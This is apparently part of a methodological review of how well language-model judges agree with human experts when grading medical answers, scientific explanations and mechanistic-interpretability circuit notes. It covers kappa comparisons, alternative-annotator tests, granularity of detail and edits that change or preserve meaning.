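How well a judge agreed with the physician also depended on which model had written the answer. Three of the five models wrote long answers, averaging 1,600 to 1,900 characters. The other two, which had received extra training, averaged 121 and 296. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, wrongly accepted 39% of the non-equivalent long answers but only 15% of the short ones. It also wrongly rejected 20% of the equivalent long answers and 48% of the short ones. It therefore favoured long answers whether or not they were right, and a benchmark that used it as a judge would put systems that write short answers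 at an unfair disadvantage. GPT-5.1 showed no such pattern, rejecting about 68% of equivalent answers of either length.

Two of the paper's conclusions seem less well supported. It describes MedGemma-27B as the more consistent judge across the models that wrote the answers, but that judge's F1 score ranges from 40 to 67, compared with 53 to 67 for Qwen3-Next. The paper also says that Qwen3-Next favours answers from its own family, because its F1 was highest on those of a smaller Qwen model. But GPT-5.1 and MedGemma-27B also had their highest F1 on those answers. The physician accepted more answers from that model than from any other, which by itself tends to raise F1. For one of the other models, the physician accepted only 15 of 100 answers, so changing a judge's verdict on one of those 15 moves its recall by almost seven points.

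The physician's verdicts can also be questioned. One question is how to perform an indirect laryngoscopy, an examination of the larynx. In the reference answer, the examiner uses a mirror or a flexible endoscope passed through the nose. The physician accepted an answer that describes placing an otoscope, an instrument for looking into ears, and having the patient make sounds. If a judge rejected this answer, that would count as a false rejection, but I suspect many doctors would agree with the judge.

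 A second clinician checked only ten answers and agreed on nine, which is compatible with true agreement anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

### Experts as the yardstick

A judge can't be expected to agree with experts much better than the experts agree with each other, so its kappa should be compared with theirs. On the evolution explanations, the experts' kappa exceeded 0.81, and GPT-4o reached that level for three of the nine concepts. A kappa of 0.69 is clearly below the experts' level on those explanations, but it is close to what a physician achieves on German medical questions.

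That second figure comes from *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). Ten physicians independently marked five models' answers to 200 fill-in-the-blank questions, using a reference answer as guidance. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine, kappa was higher, at 0.709, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes.

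The judges are scored against the same majority vote, so 0.709 is the right number to compare them with. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.694, GPT-5.4 Mini 0.616, and the weakest of the nine judges 0.327. Gemini would have appeared to beat the doctors if its score had been compared with the pairwise figure of 0.612.

The comparison still slightly favours the physicians, who could abstain when a question fell outside their expertise. On the hardest questions the median physician abstained on 14% of answers, and the analysis leaves those out. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained in 19,000 verdicts, so it was scored on every answer. This difference may raise the physicians' kappa. Never abstaining is also a weakness in a judge, and kappa doesn't measure it.

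Philipp and colleagues report that four of five judges rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. This doesn't quite establish favouritism, because a judge that rates all answers leniently would show the same gap. The calculation does not subtract the judge's leniency towards other models' answers.

Other medical studies fit the idea that agreement falls as the task leaves more room for interpretation. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a judge only had to match short answers with a reference, and an expert who had not seen its verdicts agreed with 98 of 100, for a kappa of 0.96. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks for open-ended exam answers with those of six medical experts and found a kappa of 0.649. This judge also needed medical knowledge, because the reference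 was not always the only correct answer. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting information, and 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Agreement among physicians on diagnosis and safety was itself only 0.57 to 0.73.

Low agreement among experts doesn't excuse every error by a judge. Two experts may differ because a case is borderline, while the judge differs from both because it has missed the point, yet the kappa between the experts could be the same as the kappa between the judge and each expert.

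### What a high average can hide

Most sets of pairs contain many easy ones. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, had three judges decide whether 500 answers were equivalent to their references. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, gave the same verdict as GPT-5 on 92.2% of them. All three judges agreed on 445 answers. A human expert checked 70 of those and disagreed with the judges on one.

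But 410 of the 445 were unanimous rejections. At least one judge accepted 90 answers, and on 55 of those 90 the judges split. Whenever three judges split on a yes-or-no question, either one or two of them are wrong, so their average accuracy on the 55 has to lie between 33% and 67%. A judge that got half of these right and 98.6% of the rest would still score about 93% overall. For a benchmark of strong systems, whose candidates are mostly close to the reference, accuracy on the contested pairs is the more relevant figure. (The study's authors handled this sensibly by having the expert mark all 55.)

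Sample sizes can mislead as well. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.37% of 3,864 items, with a margin of error of 0.66 points either way. That margin assumes 3,864 independent items, but they came from 216 sessions, about 18 per session. If a judge misunderstands a session, it may get several of its items wrong together. The usual correction divides the number of items by

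1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. With m = 18 and a ρ of just 0.1, the 3,864 items carry about as much information as 1,430 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 1.1 points. All the answers also came from a single model, GLM-5, and no correction of this kind can show how the judge would fare with another writer.

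The French answers are also clustered, with five per question, but the paper's significance tests treat all 500 as independent. Philipp and colleagues instead resampled whole questions, keeping each question's five answers together. Their interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from 0.619 to 0.754, which is consistent with the model roughly matching the physicians or doing noticeably worse.

### When may a judge replace an expert?

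Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced a yes-or-no test for comparing a judge with experts. A judge passes if it represents a group of human raters about as well as one of the group's members does. The test can be applied to verdicts of "equivalent" or "different".

1. At least three people and the judge mark the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen pairs.
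2. Set one person aside. For each pair, calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
3. Count the pairs on which the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and the pairs on which the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both. Dividing by the number of pairs gives two rates, one for the judge and one for the person.
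4. Subtract a margin ε from the person's rate, because human verdicts cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

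Suppose that, with one expert set aside, 80 of 100 pairs are ties, the judge does better on 8 and the expert does better on 12. The judge's rate is 0.88 and the expert's is 0.92. With a margin of 0.2, the judge needs to beat 0.72, which it does easily (t = −3.6). With a margin of 0.1, it needs to beat 0.82, and 100 pairs are too few to be confident that it does (t = −1.3). The choice of margin can therefore decide the outcome, and the recommended margin is largest when the human raters are experts. The economic reasoning for this is sound, but an evaluator of scientific explanations may well want a smaller margin.

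Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features of colour but did poorly on features of shape. Evaluators of explanations would therefore benefit from testing separately for features such as the parts of a mechanism and their causal order.

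The basic test can pass a judge that accepts every pair if most of the pairs are equivalent. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs are equivalent, and three experts are each wrong on a tenth of the pairs. The judge loses to an expert on about 7 of the non-equivalent pairs and wins on about 7 equivalent pairs that the expert got wrong. The two rates are equal, so on average the judge passes, even with a margin of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, and it seems wise to use it for explanations.

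A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. It draws three human verdicts for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement within the panel changes, repeating this on many resampled sets of items. The same people need not mark every item, which helps when experts have time for only a few. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The judge passes if the loss of agreement is reliably smaller than a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). In the lopsided example, the three experts have an alpha of about 0.39, so the permitted loss is about 0.06. Including the judge that accepts everything lowers alpha to about 0.15, so that judge fails.

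Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 35% of the combinations of model and dataset, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. One dataset of photographs had known correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

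About 100 items are often enough for the test, but the people have to agree with each other to some extent. When their alpha is below 0.1, even a judge that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect an error that the judge and the experts share.

The 20 datasets cover subjects such as irony, abusive language, restaurant reviews and synthetic speech. None involves comparing scientific explanations, so passing on them doesn't show that a model can judge those. Neither test would have been possible in the French study, which had one physician for nearly all its answers. The 200 German questions, with ten physicians each, would be more than enough. Testing a model on a new set of explanations would need about 300 expert verdicts, three on each of 100 pairs.

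## Does the judge still work when explanations differ in detail?

One explanation can be more detailed than another because it makes extra claims or because it describes the same things more specifically, and judges of scientific explanations have to deal with both. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with example sentences about a skateboarder. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" makes one more claim than "The skateboarder won the competition". "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" reports the same event as "A sportsman was born in the United States", but more specifically.

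### Circuits whose parts are known

An extra claim can be wrong even when the rest of the candidate is right, and testing a judge on such cases requires knowing the true mechanism. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by using small neural networks that follow known programs. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 components in total. An AI agent gets a circuit, a few examples of its inputs and outputs, and tools for experimenting on the network. It has to explain what each component does and what the whole circuit is for.

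The known answers come from four steps:

1. A programmer writes a short program, such as one that counts or sorts, in RASP, a language whose operations a transformer can carry out. (Transformers are the kind of neural network behind language models.)
2. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into a transformer in which specific components compute the program's variables.
3. The compiled weights look nothing like those of a trained network. The makers of InterpBench, an earlier benchmark, therefore trained a second network to do the same computation in corresponding components, with a penalty for contributions from any others.
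4. A map records which trained component computes which variable. Khan and colleagues used it to trace each component back to the program, then wrote down its role.

Each component of a circuit is either an attention head, which moves information between positions in a sequence, or an MLP, which works on each position separately. Each component has a one-line note and one of five tags, and each circuit has a summary of its task.

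| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the content of each position, but not into a yes or no | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects whether a position has some property | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

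Software checks the tags. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade each of the agent's notes against the reference notes as 0 (wrong), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (correct), and Khan and colleagues rescale these grades to run from 0 to 1. The judges also mark each task summary right or wrong. When the two disagree, the lower score counts, because Khan and colleagues consider it more harmful to credit a false claim about a mechanism than to undervalue an incomplete one.

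To check the judges, two computer science graduate students with experience in machine learning graded a sample under the same rules, without knowing which system had written what. The lower score again counted. The first sample covers agents built on two language models, and the second covers agents built on four.

| Sample | Graded text | Number | Kappa between students | Kappa between judges and students |
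|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Component notes | 110 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| First | Task summaries | 62 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Second | Component notes | 68 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Second | Task summaries | 40 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

These are high values compared with most of those for medical answers. The kappas for component notes are weighted.

But the last two columns aren't directly comparable, because the second-to-last compares one student with another, while the last compares the lower of two judges' scores with the lower of two students' scores. For the second sample, Khan and colleagues also report kappa for each judge with each student, and these values show that a single judge agrees noticeably less with a student than the students agree with each other. On component notes, the four values range from 0.63 to 0.78 and average 0.72, compared with 0.83 between the students. On task summaries, they are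 all 0.73 or 0.74.

The samples are also small. Among the 62 summaries, a kappa of 0.96 corresponds to one disagreement and 0.86 to about four. Among the 40, a kappa of 0.80 also corresponds to about four. The students' reported 0.96 on those 40 can't be right, because one disagreement would give at most 0.95 and none would give 1. The figure may have been carried over from the larger sample. The students worked from the reference notes and aren't independent authorities on circuits, so the kappas show only that the judges apply the grading rules much as two careful readers do.

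### What the tags miss

Khan and colleagues ran the same agent program with four different language models. The table gives the share of correct tags and the scores for component notes and task summaries.

| Model behind the agent | Tags | Notes, GPT-5.4 as judge | Notes, Gemini as judge | Notes, lower score | Summaries, lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
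| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Qwen's tags are better than its notes, but at 67% correct they are barely more accurate than a simple rule. An agent already knows which components are attention heads. If it called every attention head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper, it would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 64%.

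The gap between tag and note scores also gives a minimum for how often a model got the coarse tag right but not the full detailed note. Qwen's notes averaged 0.25, so at most 25% of them can be fully correct. Its tags were right for 67% of components, so for at least 42% it had the right tag but a note that wasn't fully correct. The same subtraction gives at least 28% for GPT-5.4, 21% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. An evaluator who checked only the tags would have missed all of these cases.

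The Gemini judge scored the three stronger agents' notes 0.07 to 0.10 higher on average than the GPT-5.4 judge did. The average gap between the two judges' scores on a note equals the sum of their averages minus twice the average of the lower score on each note. For the GPT-5.4 agent, this gap is 0.14. A one-step disagreement is a gap of 0.5, so the judges disagreed on between 14% and 28% of that agent's notes, depending on how many disagreements were two steps. For Qwen, the range is only 5% to 10%. The judges disagreed more often about the better agents, whose notes were more often nearly right.

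Each judge accepted slightly more task summaries than the other judge did from the agent built on its own model. The GPT-5.4 judge accepted 73% of the GPT-5.4 agent's summaries, and the Gemini judge accepted 67%. For the Gemini agent, the GPT-5.4 judge accepted 85% and the Gemini judge 90%. These gaps amount to four or five summaries each, and both judges ranked the four agents in the same order. Keeping the lower of the two scores prevents either judge from raising a result alone, but a correct note loses credit whenever one judge scores it too low.

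### The right role with the wrong mechanism

One of the 84 circuits reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It has two components. An MLP marks each letter 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't. An attention head then averages the marks so far. This head weights every position equally, though attention heads can give some positions more weight than others.

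One agent's note correctly describes the attention head as reading the marks and computing the running fraction of "x", but adds that the head "attends preferentially to 'x' positions". Khan and colleagues grade this note 1, partly correct.

The extra claim changes what the head would compute. Suppose each "x" gets three times the weight of any other letter, and the sequence is c, x, a, b, x.

| Position | Letter | Equal weights | Triple weight on "x" |
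|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x | 1/2 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 3 | a | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 4 | b | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 5 | x | 2/5 = 0.40 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

If k of the first t letters are "x" and each "x" gets w times the normal weight, the average is wk / (wk + t − k). This equals the true fraction k/t only if w is 1, every letter so far is "x", or none is. Once an "x" has appeared, the average approaches 1 as w grows, so with a large w the head would indicate whether there has been an "x" yet instead of the fraction of letters that are "x".

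So the agent's note contradicts itself, because the weighting it describes would not produce the stated fraction. A judge can work this out without the reference, and may have to, because the full reference note is "Aggregates prefix fraction by attending over previous positions." This doesn't mention equal weights, so it appears compatible with the agent's note. The evidence for the error is in the network's actual attention pattern. If the reference included "with equal weights", a judge could find the error by comparing the two notes.

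The grading scale also can't separate a note with too little detail from one with the wrong detail. The students' instructions allow a 1 for a note that captures the main role but is vague, incomplete or wrong about part of the mechanism. "This head combines information from earlier letters" would presumably get a 1 for being vague, the same score as the note with the false claim, even though Khan and colleagues say that over-crediting false claims is the worse error.

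A judge may also notice the false detail and forgive it. *RealMath-Eval* attributes its cases of over-marked mathematics less to missed errors than to how the judge converted errors into marks. The experts insisted on the steps in the marking scheme, while the judge was lenient when a solution followed a plausible path or reached the correct result. The note about the attention head does both. Khan and colleagues' kappas can't show how often judges forgive such errors, because they pool these cases with notes that are plainly right and notes that describe an entirely different function.

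Finer distinctions matter more in networks that nobody built to a specification. Khan and colleagues also had agents explain ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses or appears to use when it adds three numbers. One attention head carries the third number to the end of the sequence, and another is its backup. Removing only the backup lowers accuracy from 100% to 98%, but removing it when the main head is already suppressed lowers accuracy from 75% to 41%. The explanation "carries the third number" is true of both heads but doesn't distinguish the main head from the backup.

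Three people, rather than language models, graded the notes on these ten components. The Claude agent got eight right and two partly right. The Gemini agent, which had the best notes on the small circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal related to the answer for a cause of the answer. The study's evidence on judges comes only from the small circuits, so we don't know whether a language model judge would have caught those errors.

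### A candidate broader than the reference

The opposite problem arises when the candidate is more general than the reference. In *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026) built DiscoPER, a system that looks for patterns in wildlife observations without being given a question. They test it on patterns from published ecology, nine in a dataset of 800 observations and twelve in a larger one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares each claim that has passed DiscoPER's statistical tests with the list of known patterns and grades the best match 0, 1 or 2.

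The judge's instructions require the same underlying ecological mechanism, but not the same wording. An explanation at a higher taxonomic level, or about a different example species, gets the full 2 points if its core mechanism is the same. In Zhao and colleagues' example, "Migratory insects shift northward in spring" should match "Monarch butterfly latitude increases March–August".

They inspected every match with a score of 2 in their main experiments and agreed with the judge on 95%. That is reassuring about those matches, but a pattern counts as discovered if its best score is 1 or more, and a claim can get a 1 even if it is too vague or captures only part of the relationship. They didn't check the matches that scored 1 or the claims that the judge rejected, so their check can't give a false acceptance rate. And if they followed the same generous rule as the judge, their agreement shows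 only that the judge applied the rule, which an ecologist might not accept.

There are good reasons to be somewhat lenient when an explanation is more general than the reference. The monarch is the only insect in the smaller dataset, so a claim about "migratory insects" and a claim about monarchs make the same predictions there. The reference's level of detail also depends partly on which species someone happened to study. A system that found the pattern but described it one level more generally has arguably still found it.

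Strict judges also make mistakes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human ones on questions about statutes. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, and accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific, and an evaluator who penalises every missing detail will make errors like these.

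The case against full credit starts with an ambiguity in "broader". The date "1879" is broader than "March 1879" because it is less specific, and it follows from the more detailed date. "Migratory insects shift northward" may be a stronger claim than the reference. If it means all migratory insects, it makes a claim about moths and dragonflies that the monarch data can't support. If it means some of them, it follows from the reference and is weaker. If it means that migratory insects typically do this, neither claim entails the other.

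Sentences like this, which ascribe something to a whole category without a word such as "all" or "some", are called generics. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and language models interpret them differently. Language models also tend to produce them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) describes how language model summaries extend findings beyond what the original text supports. A summary may drop the quantity ("75% of patients") or change a result from the past tense to the present, so a report about one sample becomes a general claim. A judge that gives full marks for a higher taxonomic level rewards the same kind of overgeneralization.

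In the monarch example, "spring" also doesn't cover all of March to August, and the claim doesn't mention a hemisphere, although another of the nine patterns is that seasons invert south of the equator. Neither sentence describes what makes the insects move, so the judge is comparing two regularities rather than two mechanisms in the sense used for circuits.

Loose matching also makes patterns hard to tell apart. Three of the nine are northward movements in spring, by monarchs, barn swallows and American robins. "Migratory animals move north in spring" would fit any of them. Zhao and colleagues let each claim match only one pattern, which reduces the problem, but a system could in principle get credit for all three by rewording the claim.

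Partial credit is a natural compromise, and DiscoveryBench's half credit for a broader relationship is one version of it. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, derive the amount of credit from the amount of information. For a correct date,

credit = log(1000 / width) / log(1000 / finest width)

where the width is the number of years that the answer leaves open, the finest width is one day (1/365 of a year), and 1,000 years is the range that counts as no information. A correct century earns 0.18, a decade 0.36, a year 0.54 and a day 1. A wrong answer earns −1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

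The same paper shows why truth alone isn't enough. Ellinger and Groh compared models' answers with fixed templates that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as the statement that a book "was written by an author". A correct answer beat an incorrect one, and if both were correct, the more detailed answer won. The templates won more often than they lost against all four models, both before and after training. Against the most successful model, they won 48% of comparisons and lost 33%. A scientific explanation can be empty in the same way ("the gene affects growth through some pathway"), but its detail is rarely as easy to measure as the width of a date, so someone has to judge how much credit it deserves.

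### Telling the judge how much detail to require

The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of judge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had judges rate explanations of why a request was denied. If there were two grounds for the denial, an explanation that mentions only one can be true but useless, because the request would still be denied after fixing that one. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5.

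Those correctness ratings barely separated explanations that would lead to approval from the rest. Their AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, was 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5. One of the same judges, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97 when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. These judges had the facts of each case instead of a reference explanation, but asking only whether two explanations match is as vague as asking for a correctness rating.

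In their prompt for judging short factual answers, Ellinger and Groh tell the judge to treat correctness separately from specificity and add, "Do not impose a minimum level of specificity." With that rule, GPT-6 Luna agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 96 answers (kappa 0.87). Agreement was 90% before the annotator looked anything up online, and part of the difference may come from broad answers that were true but missing from the reference list.

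Deciding which of two answers is more detailed was harder. Two annotators agreed on 68% of 200 pairs (kappa 0.55), and after discussion they still called 21 pairs impossible to compare. GPT-6 Luna agreed with their final labels on 74% (kappa 0.62). The two kappas can't be compared directly, because the judge was scored against agreed labels and the annotators against each other. People had trouble ranking even dates, places and names by detail, which is one more reason for the evaluator to state the level of detail required.

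A better prompt specifies how the candidate must relate to the reference. The table applies three rules literally to the monarch pattern.

| Candidate | Zhao and colleagues' rule | Must follow from the reference | Must cover the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs move north between March and August | 2 | Accept | Accept |
| The latitude of monarchs varies over the year | 1, which counts as discovered | Accept | Reject |
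| Migratory insects shift northward in spring | 2 | Reject, unless it means "some" | Reject, because it leaves out the summer |
| Barn swallows shift northward in spring | 2, as a different example species | Reject | Reject |

The right rule depends on the purpose. The first suits a search for general patterns, the second a check for false claims, and the third a test of whether a system has recovered a particular finding. For the attention head, a prompt could tell the judge to fail any candidate that omits or misstates which positions the head reads, how it weights them or what it outputs. It could also ask the judge to list missing details and false details in separate fields.

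*Searching for What Matters* (2026) requires each claim to list its variables, the direction and size of the effect, and any condition under which it holds. Software shortlists possible matches by their variables, condition, and effect size and shape, and Claude Opus 4.8 then decides whether the two claims in each match are equivalent. The difference between monarchs and migratory insects would appear in the condition. A claim that the data support but that matches no known mechanism still counts towards precision, though not towards recall, so a true generalisation about insects could earn credit without being judged equivalent to the monarch finding.

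A second judge can show how much a result depends on which model is the judge. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to check whether 103 machine-generated hypotheses appeared in published papers, and o3 found matches for 40. Its three votes were unanimous on 33 of those. GPT-5, which didn't see o3's answers, confirmed 18 of the 33 and none of the other seven. Without expert labels, we can't tell whether o3 was too lenient or GPT-5 too strict. Counting only the confirmed matches would lower the share of hypotheses found in papers from 39% to 17%.

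## Do judges respond to the mechanism or to the wording?

The protein SGK1 helps form the cells that break down bone. Suppose the reference explanation for this is "SGK1 phosphorylates STAT3, which raises the level of MYCL." Phosphorylating a protein means attaching a phosphate group to it, which often switches the protein on or off. The candidate "MYCL raises the level of STAT3, which SGK1 phosphorylates" uses the same nine words but moves MYCL from the end of the causal chain to the start. The candidate "Serum/glucocorticoid-regulated kinase 1 adds a phosphate group to APRF, and APRF then increases L-Myc" describes the same mechanism as the reference but shares no words with it, because it uses other names for all three proteins.

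An evaluator can use these candidates to test whether a judge responds to the mechanism or to the wording. The evaluator takes a reference explanation and writes two versions of it, a paraphrase that keeps the mechanism and a small edit that changes it. A good judge accepts the paraphrase and rejects the edited version. Nobody has to label the pairs afterwards, as long as each version keeps or changes the mechanism as intended.

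Passing one half proves little. A judge that accepts everything gets every paraphrase right, and a judge that rejects everything catches every corruption. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this into two measures:

- Invariance (S) is the share of meaning-preserving edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity (R) is the share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes.

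A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The mean of S and R is 0.5 for both. A judge that changes its verdict at random, regardless of the edit, also has S + R = 1 on average. Only a sum above 1 is evidence that the judge distinguishes the two kinds of edit.

### Corrupted pathways

In *BIOME-Bench*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran both halves of the test on biological explanations. Their benchmark has 1,347 tasks in which a model receives a pathway and a list of altered molecules and must explain how the molecules interact. A language model wrote the reference explanations from the abstracts of published papers. Two experts checked 50 of them against the abstracts and found no errors.

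The judge, Qwen3-32B, compares a candidate explanation with the reference and grades it from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria: phenotype coverage (whether it mentions the biological outcomes it should), causal reasoning, factuality and freedom from hallucination (invented content). To test the judge, Wei and colleagues made two versions of each reference. One paraphrased it, keeping the same entities, relations and causal meaning. The other was equally fluent but replaced key entities, relations or both.

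| Grade | Paraphrased | Corrupted | Fall, as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype coverage | 4.66 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Causal reasoning | 4.92 | 3.17 | 45% |
| Factuality | 5.00 | 2.21 | 70% |
| Freedom from hallucination | 5.00 | 2.48 | 63% |
| Average | 4.89 | 2.82 | 53% |

The lowest grade is 1, so a paraphrase graded 5.00 can lose at most four points, and the last column accounts for this limit. Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge is valid. The corruptions clearly affect the judge's grades, and they affect its factuality grade strongly.

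The causal reasoning grade alone would barely separate a deliberately falsified explanation from a weak model's genuine attempt. Corrupted references averaged 3.17 on this grade, while genuine attempts by Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B averaged 3.31 and 3.26. The factuality grade separates them easily, since no model's attempts averaged below 3.89.

The averages also don't show how often the judge accepted a corrupted explanation. The mean of 3.17 for causal reasoning could arise if the judge gave 54% of the corrupted explanations a 5 and the rest a 1, or if it gave nearly all of them a 3. For factuality, at most 30% can have received a 5. The false acceptance rate could be anywhere from zero to quite high, depending on the grade and on the minimum score an evaluator counts as acceptance.

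It is also unclear how hard the corruptions were to detect. The paper doesn't report the number of replacements per explanation, separate results for entities and relations, or any human check of the edited texts. An explanation with five wrong proteins is much easier to catch than one with a single wrong verb.

The design also doesn't rule out a judge that only matches names. The paraphrases keep the names of the molecules, and many of the corruptions replace them. A judge that only counted how many of the reference's names appear in the candidate would give the paraphrases full marks and lower its grade whenever a protein had changed, without following the causal chain. It would miss replaced relations, such as "inhibits" for "activates", but a combined average doesn't show how much of the drop in grades came from those. It would also accept the nine-word sentence that puts MYCL first.

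### A coverage measure that ignores false claims

BIOME-Bench has a second way to compare explanations, based on a list of facts from the reference. Each fact, or tuple, consists of a source, a relation and a target, along with the state of each entity and the condition under which the relation holds. A language model, again Qwen3-32B, reads the candidate and selects the tuples that it supports. The score is

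coverage = number of tuples selected / number of tuples in the reference

The model may select only from the reference's own list, so it cannot add tuples. But this also makes coverage a form of recall, so, like the recall scores for chemistry hypotheses, it does not penalize false additions. A candidate could get credit for the true claim that SGK1 phosphorylates STAT3 even if it also included the false claim that SGK1 removes phosphate from STAT3.

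Catching false additions is therefore left to the judge, and the two methods rank the models differently. Of ten models, Qwen3-32B had the highest coverage (45.4%) but the lowest grades for phenotype coverage, causal reasoning and factuality. GPT-5.2 had the lowest coverage (37.5%) and some of the highest grades. Wei and colleagues take this to suggest that coverage measures the breadth of entities mentioned more than the quality of the causal account. They may be right, but Qwen3-32B also selected the tuples, and it may have matched its own phrasing more easily. No experts graded the candidates, so the results can't show which method is more accurate.

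### Edits that keep every name

Chen and colleagues prevented judges from relying on name matching by leaving every entity, number and finding unchanged. They edited only how much a scientific sentence claims relative to its evidence. In the sentence "The method may improve performance in this basin," a scope edit might replace "this basin" with "all basins" to widen what the claim covers, and a strength edit might delete "may" to make the claim firmer.

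They made the edits in three steps:

1. A language model made one edit to a sentence, keeping its length within 10% of the original.
2. A model from a different family checked that the facts and the style were unchanged and that only the intended feature had moved.
3. Three people saw both sentences, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supports. A meaning-changing edit counted only if the majority saw the intended change, and a harmless one only if the majority saw none.

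The final set had 246 meaning-changing edits and 96 harmless ones. Seven judges from other model families then graded the sentences. For each judge, Chen and colleagues set how large a difference in grades counted as a changed verdict, so that the verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. This makes the judges comparable, since any judge can look more sensitive if its verdict changes more often.

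On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the harmless edits (invariance 0.945) and 31.9% of the meaningful ones (sensitivity 0.319). They therefore distinguished the two kinds of edit, but they missed about two thirds of the changes that people had confirmed.

| Edit | Kind | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
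| Restate one observation as a standing property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Delete the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
| Delete a hedge ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | Harmless | 8.4% |
| Make the style more formal | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Harmless | 2.9% |

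All seven judges were more sensitive to scope than to strength, with average sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262. The length of the edits doesn't fully explain the gap, because strengthening a quantifier changed sentence length by a median of only 3.2%, one of the smallest changes in the set, but was among the edits judges caught most often.

The models sometimes detected a change but classified it as unimportant. In an early version of the study, the model that checked the edits also had to confirm that each one made the claim stronger. It rejected 12 out of 12 valid strength edits, each time identifying the change but classifying it as immaterial. Chen and colleagues then had people make that decision instead.

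Results on customer reviews support the same conclusion. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), the judge gpt-oss-120b accepted 58% to 68% of edits that changed the strength of an opinion. Requiring a second judge to agree cut this to 18% or less, but on restaurant reviews the two judges together rejected half of the edits that people had labelled correct.

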